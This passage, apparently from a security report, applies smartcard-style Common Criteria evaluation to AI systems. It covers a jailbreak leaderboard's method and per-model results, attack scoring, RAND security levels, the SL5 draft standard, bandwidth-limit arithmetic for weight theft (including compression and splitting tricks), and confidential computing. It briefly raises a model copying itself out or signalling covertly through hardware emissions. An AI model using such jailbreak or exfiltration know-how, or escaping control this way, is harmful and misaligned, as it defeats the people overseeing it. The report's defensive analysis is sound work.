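In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured effort in dollars instead. In July 2026 they tested four companies' models through the companies' paid developer interfaces. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five fields. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 more requests, and those that passed that round on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in a field.

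| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's combinations | Cost to find one: chemical | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 | over $14,200 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 | over $14,200 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

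The costs assume an attacker who searches at random. Each cost is roughly the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of combinations the attacker would try and the number of attempts spent on each. The attacker drops any combination that fails a quick test on eight requests and tests the others on about a hundred. An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay about six times as much for Grok and eight times as much for Gemini, taking the median across fields. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the estimated costs.

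The counts are probably too low. On 600 responses labelled by people, the automated graders missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound for searches that found nothing, so it cannot be used to judge whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol.

The leaderboard is also weak evidence of how well a model resists skilled attackers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5 either, but CybersecAsia reports that AISI found one within hours of testing. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test. Even so, the leaderboard leaves out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, and those methods work best against strong safeguards.

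### Finding an attack and using it

One objection to all these figures is that they measure the work of the first attacker, who may spend 3,700 hours finding a text that anyone else can then paste in a minute.

Smart card evaluators who follow ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) score identification (finding the attack and showing that it works) separately from exploitation (repeating it on another card). They assume that a different person carries out the exploitation, following a script from the identification phase. An attack that takes between an hour and a day scores 1 point for time in identification and 3 in exploitation. The evaluators then add the totals for the two phases. In an example by Mao (2025), of the laboratory company Applus+, an attack on a device's firmware update scores 14 for each phase, or 28 altogether.

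The same rules cover an attack that takes no effort to repeat. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores zero. A universal jailbreak and a stolen weight file are both much like a master key.

Separate scoring therefore resolves the objection only if evaluators report both numbers. An attack that scores 18 for finding it and 0 for using it has the same total as one that scores 9 for each, but the first is far more dangerous once someone publishes it. ENISA also lets certification bodies decide when the work of developing a new type of attack stops counting toward the score, so a product's score can fall even if the product hasn't changed.

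Developers of AI services can change the product for everyone at once, which card makers mostly cannot do. CybersecAsia reports that after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic updated a classifier and said that it blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases. A fix like this makes a published attack script nearly useless, but someone has to keep testing after release to know when a fix is needed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. No such fix exists for stolen weights, so the developer's only protection is the effort needed to steal them the first time.

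### AI attackers

The table also assumes that time and expertise are scarce, and AI is making both less scarce. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. Attacks on safeguards are becoming automated too. In February 2026, AISI announced what it believes is the first automated method to defeat the Constitutional Classifiers.

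Suppose a layman with a capable AI agent repeats the two attacks on Larkfield. In the higher reading of the jailbreak, the points for time, expertise and equipment disappear, and the total drops from 18 to 4. The theft loses 6 points for expertise but still takes more than two months, because the monitoring limits how fast anyone can copy the file. It scores 27, so the cluster still passes level 5. If the agent could also work out the layout of the cluster after breaking in, the score would drop by another 7 points to 20, and the cluster would fail level 5.

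AI attackers undermine points for skill much more than points for slow copying or restricted access, which remain fairly reliable. This is a problem for safeguards, because anyone with an account can attack them.

An AI agent used in an attack could be scored as equipment. Common Criteria classes equipment as bespoke if its distribution is controlled, and as standard if anyone can readily get it. A model that only its developer can use would add 7 points to the score, but would add none once the public could use it. This keeps the table usable, but each score would need a date and the name of the strongest model available to attackers. Thresholds that took years to settle for smart cards might need revising with every major model release.

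Laboratories can also use AI to attack the products they evaluate, which should help them keep up with attackers who use it. *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a panel at the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), discussed how AI affects the calculation of attack potential. Its programme lists the reliability of AI-assisted analysis and a possible loss of evaluators' skills among the risks.

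### Known flaws in a new model

A search of public sources for flaws works best on a product that has been out for a while. Patel notes that these searches are done by name. A model released last week may have no published flaws under its own name. There is also no good way to report jailbreaks, which probably limits how many are published even for older models.

At levels 1 and 2, Common Criteria expects evaluators to know what appears in security mailing lists and regular bulletins, but not in conference papers or university theses. Much of the research on attacking models appears in papers, so an AI product would need at least level 3, or a special rule, for evaluators to be expected to know that research.

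Evaluators can search for types of attack instead of product names. ISO/IEC (2012) already directs evaluators of ordinary software to public catalogues of common weaknesses and attack patterns. FAR.AI's collection is a similar resource for jailbreaks. Most of its techniques come from papers, code repositories and online communities. The team adapted them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts.

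The results suggest that old techniques carry over to new models. In four of the five fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The exception was biology, where ten of the expert's combinations had worked on Grok 4.3 but none worked on Grok 4.5. An evaluator with this catalogue would have found serious flaws in Grok 4.5 without any published report about it.

The same evaluator would have found nothing in Fable 5 or Sol. To test products like these, a laboratory would also need people with time to invent attacks. Biometric testers similarly get up to a week to improve on the fakes in their toolbox.

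## Security levels for model weights compared with a protection profile

Common Criteria evaluators score individual attacks on a product, whereas people who work on preventing weight theft more often use a scale that grades an organisation's whole defence by the strongest attacker it could probably keep out. The research institute RAND published this scale in 2024, when AI companies were promising to match their security to their models' capabilities but had not specified what measures this would require.

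### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of the attacks are routine, such as stealing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, reading the signals that a computer gives off, breaking in with weapons, and finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

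The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and rated how feasible each attack was for each class on a scale of 1 to 5. They generally placed each security measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Every level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
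|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers of security |
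| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Eight of the attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider these vectors.

The feasibility ratings roughly summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The ratings are also for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so a high rating does not mean the attack would work on a hardened data centre. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

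### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include staff from AI developers, data centre operators and chip makers. The project says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, unless developers change course, AI will probably start automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

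The group issued a first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 specialists who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, work for years, spend up to $1 billion and can use a state's infrastructure. The draft covers only measures that developers must plan years in advance, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

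This attacker is stronger than any that a Common Criteria evaluation requires a product to withstand. The highest level of vulnerability analysis covers attacks that score up to 24 points. An attack rated at the maximum for every factor would score 57, and a state with a thousand specialists could presumably carry it out. Passing at that level would therefore not show that a weight store meets SL5. RAND adds that estimates of an attack's cost can mislead when the attacker is a state, because the state may already have built the tools for earlier operations.

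Under the draft, developers train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in weight enclaves, which are isolated sections of this network that contain the chips for training and running the model. Each enclave is at a single site. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so programmers cannot try out code interactively. Researchers work in the rest of the network, as do AI models that write and run their own experiments. The draft also calls for tamper-resistant chips and for vetted staff who enter sensitive areas in pairs.

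These rules would restrict what a developer can do with a model. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, could not serve customers over the internet from such a network. The draft is mainly for models that a company uses internally, above all to automate its own research. Training one model at several sites would also become difficult, because enclaves may not connect directly to each other and must move large amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

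### How long a bandwidth limit delays a thief

A model is useless if nothing can leave its enclave, so the draft lets data out but requires hardware to limit the rate. This works because a weight file is much larger than the answers people need from the model. The limit slows a thief even if nobody notices the theft, and it applies equally to a model copying itself out.

If a file contains *W* bytes and the link carries *b* bits per second, copying the file takes

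*T = 8W / b* seconds.

One terabyte is 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 megabit per second, copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours.

The calculation assumes that the thief uses the entire link continuously, needs the whole file, cannot compress it and cannot get it out another way. In practice, ordinary answers would use part of the link and slow the theft. But a thief who could run a compression program inside the enclave might cut the copying time to 23 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though the stolen model would work somewhat less well. A thief with access to four enclaves holding the same model could also finish in 23 days by taking a quarter of the file from each. The limit also does not prevent someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

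Even 93 days is short for an attacker who works for years. The developer would have to limit the link to about 0.25 megabits per second to make copying one terabyte take a year. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate, because it depends on the model's size and on the attacker.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their practicality probably depends on the use. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a link of 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That is plenty for a team of researchers reading answers, but 300 AI agents writing 100 tokens per second each would nearly fill it. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, and moving systems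 that need a lot of data into the enclave.

A hardware limit of 1 megabit per second would also raise the attack scores for Larkfield. In the earlier example, monitoring forced thieves to spend two months copying two terabytes, and the whole attack scored 10 points for elapsed time. Under that limit, the copying alone would take 185 days, and the time score would rise to 19. The attack by the layman whose AI agent worked out the cluster's layout would then score 29 points instead of 20, so the cluster would pass level 5 of the vulnerability analysis.

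The limit gives little protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe in a joint advisory how six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models. A billion tokens is about four gigabytes, which would pass through a 1 megabit per second link in nine hours. The companies get a model with some of the same abilities, not the original weights, but RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors. An air gap would keep outside customers away from the model, so the defence for a model on sale to the public has to come from account controls and monitoring.

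### What a control catalogue leaves open

The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It covers 43 controls in ten families, adding guidance and filling in values without replacing the original controls. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add, which is a practical advantage over a new standard.

A control describes what an organisation should have or do. Like Common Criteria requirements, many controls contain assignments and selections. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation specifies. Under the draft, developers should concentrate on operations involving sensitive models and their encryption keys, and a specially vetted custodian must take part in operations on the weights. But the draft does not list the actions, so two developers could both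 follow the control while requiring approval for different actions.

The control on data theft requires an organisation to prevent it and to test its defences at intervals. The draft adds the bandwidth limit but doesn't specify a rate, a testing interval or what result would count as failure. NIST's companion document, SP 800-53A, gives general procedures for assessing its controls, but an assessor would still have to decide what a test against a state attacker involves. The company's own security chief or site manager approves the secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

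A catalogue can also link controls to threats, as a separate RAND list of controls for model weights does for each entry. For example, it recommends isolating weight storage to counter model theft, among other threats. But "model theft" appears beside most of the controls, including those for encryption, backups and door badges, so a reader cannot tell which kind of thief each control is meant to stop. The list also includes no tests for the controls.

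A protection profile has to be more specific than a set of security levels, because it ties each requirement to a particular attacker's action against a particular asset, and to a test an evaluator can carry out.

### A one-page profile for a weight store

A profile for Larkfield and its competitors might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The servers that store and run one model's weights, their key manager, and the gateway through which all data leave |
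| Assets | The weights, the keys that decrypt them, and the access log |
| Threats | **Outsider:** someone who controls another machine on the company's network reads the weights. **Insider:** one dishonest administrator exports them. **Slow leak:** someone running code inside the store sends them out disguised as answers. |
| Assumptions | Guards keep intruders away from the machines. Every other copy of the weights is in a store that meets the same profile. Administrators do not conspire with each other. |
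| Objectives | Only approved software can read the weights. Nobody can export them alone. Copying them through the gateway takes at least a year. Every attempt to read or export them leaves a record. |

Four requirements would follow from the objectives:

| Requirement | Threat | Evaluator's test |
|---|---|---|
| The store shall decrypt the weights only for software signed by [assignment: signing authority]. | Outsider | Request the weights from every type of account, then with an altered copy of the approved software. |
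| The store shall export the weights only after [assignment: number, at least two] administrators approve. | Insider | Log in as one administrator and try to export the weights, approve the request twice, and switch off the rule. |
| The gateway's hardware shall limit all outgoing data to [assignment: rate], so that copying the weights takes at least 365 days. | Slow leak | Send data from inside the store as fast as possible through every connection at once, and measure how much arrives. |
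| The store shall log every attempt to read or export the weights, and shall prevent administrators from altering the log. | Outsider and insider | Make each kind of attempt, check the log, then try to delete the entry as an administrator. |

Larkfield would have to set the rate at or below about 0.5 megabits per second for its two terabytes. The bandwidth limit is the most likely of the four requirements to need an extended component.

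The main advantage of a protection profile over a control catalogue is that Larkfield could clearly fail it. If a single administrator manages to export the file, the store does not meet the profile, however good the company's written procedures are. Buyers and governments could also compare developers, because each would face the same threats and tests. The assumption about other copies would be especially useful because Larkfield would have to account for copies on the training cluster and researchers' workstations. RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

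The profile covers only a small part of what RAND describes. Its requirements address malicious code, stolen passwords, flaws in access control and a single bribed administrator, but not sabotaged chips, two administrators who conspire, or signals that escape through radio emissions. The SL5 draft has controls for all three. It requires shielded racks partly because an advanced AI model might use its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a company with a certified weight store could still be easy to steal from.

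A profile would also be premature for some of these measures. It would have to specify a minimum copying time, and experts still disagree about whether bandwidth limits work at all. RAND warns that a very prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own security needs.

It is probably most sensible to use a protection profile for the store and a control catalogue for the organisation around it, including checks on staff and sites. The two are already connected, since NIST's explanation of its control on developers' designs refers readers to Parts 2 and 3 of Common Criteria.

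### What developers claim about their own security

Developers make many of their commitments on weight security in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes protection against theft, was 21%.

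Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so actual security could be better or worse. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to have a framework.

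Anthropic's August 2026 risk report puts sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's current safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet has good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose.

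When a company states which attackers its security claim excludes, readers can see the claim's limits, much as they can with a security target. The exclusions also make the claim hard to place on RAND's scale. SL3 covers insider threats, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders may fall short of SL3, depending on how it defines "sophisticated".

Outside assessments published in December 2026 point to a similar level. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reports that both companies lack sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. According to Faisal, citing a *Financial Times* article, two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

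The objection to the exact rating is reasonable. RAND wrote in 2024 that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial. An evaluator using the profile above would need an account on the weight store and a way to run code inside it. But the objection does not affect the main conclusion, since Anthropic also concedes in its report that it cannot reliably stop capable states.

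CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* also describes an actual break-in to OpenAI's systems, by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. The break-in is weak evidence about the security of the weights themselves, because a weight store may have further defences behind the ones the researchers passed. It is stronger evidence that attackers other than states can get inside a leading AI company.

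RAND's scale does not specify which level a developer should reach, and developers now largely decide this themselves. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If the government agreed, it could write the protection profile itself and include sophisticated insiders among the threats, so that developers could not leave them out.

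## Certified security chips and the protection of model weights

An operator that encrypts model weights still has to store the decryption key somewhere. Banks and passport offices also have to store keys, and they use secure elements, which are tamper-resistant chips that hold keys and perform cryptographic operations. Tony Boswell, who began evaluating products in 1987, wrote for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* in 2012 that people regarded smartcards as one of the most successful applications of Common Criteria. However, evaluators have missed serious flaws in these chips, in one case for 14 years. The chips are also far too slow to run a large model.

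### A small product with a shared profile

Security chips are easier to evaluate than most products because they are small and their function changes little. Their current protection profile is *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), by Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales. It is better known as PP-0084 and replaced a 2014 version. The target of evaluation is a processor with its memory, ports, protective circuits and guidance documents, plus any software the manufacturer supplies. Software that a bank adds later is outside the target, but the chip has to protect it like any other data.

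The profile lists seven threats. An attacker might measure the chip's power consumption or emissions to work out a secret, probe its wires, alter its circuits, or cause errors with light or an unusual voltage. The attacker might also provoke a leak by combining these methods, misuse the factory's test functions, or exploit poor random numbers. The only service every chip must offer is a physical random number generator. Cryptographic services and four other functions are in optional packages.

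PP-0084 assumes that nobody controls a chip or its surroundings once it is in use, so an attacker may have physical possession of it. Most security targets for office equipment instead assume a locked room. Evaluators get the complete design, which they need because some protections against physical attack cannot be tested through any interface. The manufacturer has to show that those protections exist, for instance by using the layout.

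Chips must also pass the highest level of vulnerability analysis. On the smartcard version of the points table, this means withstanding every attack that scores 30 points or fewer (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, much more effort than evaluators spend searching for publicly known flaws in a router.

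### A confidential list of attacks

Two laboratories could still spend three months on the same chip and try different attacks. According to Boswell, Common Criteria's general method does little to keep evaluations consistent or to show whether the attacks are close to the state of the art. Smartcard specialists therefore agreed on the details among themselves. Eurosmart, the European digital security industry's association, runs their group, JHAS. The group includes certification bodies, laboratories, chip developers and users, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*.

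JHAS's guide to scoring attacks is public, but its catalogue of attack methods is confidential. Eurosmart's *Response to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the EU Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that such catalogues must stay restricted because they describe how to carry out the attacks. Laboratories also need the means to perform these attacks. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of smart cards and similar devices* (2023) sets out which ones a laboratory must be able to perform on its own premises.

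Secrecy lets laboratories share attacks that still work on cards in use, but it also prevents buyers from seeing which attacks the evaluators tried and outside researchers from pointing out what is missing from the list. Manufacturers are closely involved throughout. Four of them sponsored PP-0084, and an STMicroelectronics employee directs JHAS. Germany's BSI certified the profile, which provides some independent control.

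### Building on a certified chip

A smartcard usually combines a chip from one company with software from others. Companies wanted to evaluate a platform once and reuse it for several applications and customers, according to ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024). In a composite evaluation, the laboratory examining the finished card relies on the chip's certificate and concentrates on the software and how it uses the chip. ENISA estimates that this work takes one to three person-months.

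The first laboratory writes a special report for the second. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) allows the second laboratory and its certification body to see this report, but not the software developer. The developer gets the chip's security target and guidance. The guidance must explain what the software has to do and which attack each instruction prevents. For example, PP-0084 warns that attackers may learn a secret from timing if the software takes longer to process some values than others. The chip cannot prevent this alone, so the second laboratory checks that the developer followed the instructions.

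The chip should have been evaluated at least as strictly as the finished product. The chip's evaluation report can be at most 18 months old when the laboratory evaluating the finished product submits its own results. In a chain of products, this limit applies to the oldest report. The certification body can demand a new assessment sooner if attack methods have changed a great deal.

All of this can also apply beyond smartcards. Larkfield, the invented AI company, could build its key manager on a certified chip and then have its weight store evaluated on top of the key manager. This would be better than two unrelated evaluations because a laboratory would check that each layer meets the conditions set by the one below. But the weight store also depends on AI accelerators, the chips that run the model. If these have no certificate, Larkfield must either get their design evidence from the manufacturer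 or leave them outside the evaluation.

### Flaws that evaluators missed

Patel names ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail as flaws that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels. A fourth, EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. All four were in cryptographic code.

The ROCA vulnerability, published in 2017, affected an Infineon library that generates RSA keys. The prime numbers it generated had a hidden pattern, so an attacker could calculate some private keys from the public keys alone, without touching the chip. The library had been in use for at least five years, and Estonia's identity cards were among the products affected.

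The other three flaws affected ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. To sign a message with hash *h*, the chip picks a fresh random number *k*, derives a value *r* from it, and uses its private key *d* to calculate

*s = k*⁻¹(*h + rd*) mod *n*,

where *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

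*d = r*⁻¹(*sk − h*) mod *n*.

An attacker who collects even a little information about *k* from many signatures can recover the private key. Minerva and TPM-Fail, both from 2019, exploited small differences in signing time that depended on the length of *k*. Among certified products, Minerva broke an Athena smartcard, and TPM-Fail broke an STMicroelectronics trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip built into computers.

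EUCLEAK exploited the calculation of *k*⁻¹, whose duration varied with the secret values. Thomas Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, detected this variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He first worked out how Infineon's code behaved on a programmable card with a similar chip, then extracted a key from a YubiKey, a device for logging in to online accounts. According to SC Media, Roche began telling the companies involved on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had a tested patch.

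The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. The researchers estimate, in a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), that the affected chips and code went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the highest level of vulnerability analysis or, for TPMs, the second highest. Certification bodies also extended certificates to changed versions nearly 30 times.

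If 80 independent evaluations each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Either laboratories were very unlikely to find it or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are plausible. Laboratories that use the same catalogue may miss the same flaws, and evaluators who reuse earlier results have less reason to look at the same code again. Composite evaluation saves work by encouraging such reuse, so many certificates may rest on only a few close examinations.

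Roche notes in *EUCLEAK* that NinjaLab had already extracted keys from a different certified chip family in 2021. That family, made by NXP, was used in Google's Titan security key and had last received a certificate in 2015.

These cases do not give a failure rate, because researchers choose which chips to attack and nobody publishes failed attempts. EUCLEAK was also much harder to exploit than ROCA. It requires physical access and expensive equipment, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database. But the same entry lists the YubiHSM 2 among the affected products. Larkfield might reasonably have used this small hardware security module, a device that keeps keys for servers, to protect its weights.

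### A guarded key and an exposed file

Larkfield can buy certified hardware for its keys. Thales, Entrust and Utimaco have obtained Common Criteria certificates for hardware security modules. Many such modules are also certified under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software. The current edition is FIPS 140-3.

With one of these modules, Larkfield could keep the weights encrypted on disk. When a server starts, it would get the key from the module, decrypt the weights and load them into its accelerators. Someone who stole a drive would get only encrypted data.

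Larkfield's module makes the key hard to extract but not necessarily hard to misuse. A thief who controls software that is allowed to request decryption can make the request. The module would need a rule about who can request decryption, and evaluators would need to test that rule as well as the chip.

Changing the key after a break-in is less useful for weights than for bank cards. In ENISA's example, a bank deactivates a lost card's keys within days, so an attack that takes a week has no practical use. But if a thief already has an encrypted copy of Larkfield's file, the old key will always open it, so even a year-long attack on the module would be worthwhile if the model was still worth stealing.

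The larger difficulty is that an accelerator needs the weights unencrypted to calculate with them, and a secure element is too slow to do the calculation instead. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, Larkfield's hardware has to read two terabytes to produce one token. A security chip that processed one megabyte per second would take 23 days per token. Accelerators read several terabytes per second, but while they work, the most valuable copy of the weights is in their memory, outside the chip that protects the key.

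### Confidential computing on accelerators

Makers of processors and accelerators try to protect this copy with confidential computing. The hardware creates an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an administrator or hacker controls the operating system. For Larkfield, this could keep its own administrators and its cloud provider's software away from the weights.

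Before sending the key, Larkfield needs to know that it is dealing with a real enclave running the right software. Remote attestation provides that evidence:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own signing key and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, its root of trust, a small part that the rest of the system relies on, records cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings.
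3. Larkfield's key manager sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The key manager checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If everything matches, it sends the weight key in a form that only the enclave can open.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. It also depends on digital signatures, usually ECDSA, so a flaw like EUCLEAK in a root of trust could let an attacker forge the evidence.

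Current accelerators also depend on other hardware for some of their protection. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, point out that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on an enclave in the server's main processor. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights in the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, avoids this dependence by letting the accelerator control access to its own memory.

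Even a perfectly isolated accelerator might leak the weights through permitted operations. One approved program could copy data into a buffer and another could send out the buffer's contents, although neither would leak anything alone. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products have no mechanism to prevent such combinations. They suggest running only larger, fixed programs checked for leaks, which would be safer but would make development harder.

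### What physical attacks have shown

According to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. PP-0084, by contrast, assumes that the attacker may be holding the chip.

The TEE.fail attack, which academic researchers demonstrated in October 2025, shows why this exclusion matters. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same output, the researchers could use the resulting patterns to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys used for attestation. With these keys they could make an unprotected machine appear protected, which also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA accelerators attached to such machines.

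An attacker with one extracted attestation key could set up a fake enclave, pass the checks made by Larkfield's key manager and receive the weight key. Larkfield could accept only machines in its inventory, but this would not help if the extracted key came from one of them.

The makers' position is still defensible for a guarded data centre, where few people could install such a device unnoticed. It is harder to defend for Larkfield, which rents its machines. The provider's technicians open servers as part of their job, and confidential computing appeals to tenants largely because it is meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

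### Whether an accelerator profile is feasible

No profile for AI accelerators seems close to publication. ICCC's 2026 programme listed talks on the new PP-0084 and on a profile for chiplet systems, in which several small chips share a package, but no title mentioned an accelerator. The chiplet work may still be useful, because large accelerators combine processing and memory chips in this way.

The smartcard method would need changes. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry association GlobalPlatform, says people apply it to products it was not designed for, partly because there are few accepted alternatives. The method focuses on physical attacks against simple software. Connected chips run complex software, receive regular patches and mainly face remote attacks, and an attacker may need to combine several weaknesses. The group plans a catalogue and a scoring method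 that also cover software attacks.

O'Donoghue also notes that many newer chips have individual keys, so breaking one does not compromise the rest. This helps less with accelerators, because every copy of the model contains the same weights, so a thief has to break only the group of accelerators that holds one copy.

A profile could cover more or less of the accelerator:

| Target of evaluation | What evaluators could test | What they would leave out |
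|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Whether attackers can extract the signing key or load unsigned firmware | Whether anyone can read the weights from memory |
| Enclave functions, in a guarded building | Whether someone who controls the server's software can read the weights or forge attestation | Physical attacks, including those by the provider's staff |
| Whole accelerator, in the attacker's hands | Whether the weights survive probing, induced faults and measurement of emissions | Flaws in Larkfield's own software |

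A protection profile for the root of trust looks feasible now. Eurosmart already has one, PP-0117, for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip such as a phone's processor, and an accelerator maker could probably adapt it. A certificate based on the adapted profile would give Larkfield better reason to believe an attestation, but the maker could too easily advertise the certificate as protection for the weights.

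The enclave functions would be more useful to evaluate, and most of the tests are easy to describe. An evaluator would take full control of the server's operating system, try to read the accelerator's memory, and request attestation with altered firmware. To protect the weights, the profile should also cover the links between accelerators, since each copy of the model is spread over several. The main obstacle is the amount of code in the firmware and drivers. Evaluators could not examine all of it as closely as they examine a smartcard chip, so the profile would probably have to start at a lower level of vulnerability analysis.

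Current accelerators seem unable to pass an evaluation of the whole device against an attacker who has physical possession of it. Their makers do not claim that they withstand physical attack, so an evaluation would mostly confirm that they don't. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must ask for them while a chip is still being designed. Customers could use a protection profile to specify precisely what they need, even before any product could pass. AI developers and governments would have reason to help write it, since chipmakers working alone might require only what their next chip can already do.

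## Checking the development environment, from training data to stored weights

A certified chip can protect the key to a finished weight file, but a thief may already have copied the weights during training, or an attacker may have planted bad examples in the training data. Common Criteria addresses such attacks through a class of assurance requirements called life-cycle support, which requires evaluators to examine how the developer builds, stores and ships the product. This examination covers guards, staff vetting and office procedures, which evaluators otherwise leave to the operational environment.

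### The families of life-cycle requirements

The class consists of families of related requirements. Most families have several levels, and the main ones have fairly clear counterparts in AI development. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

| Family | What evaluators check | Counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|
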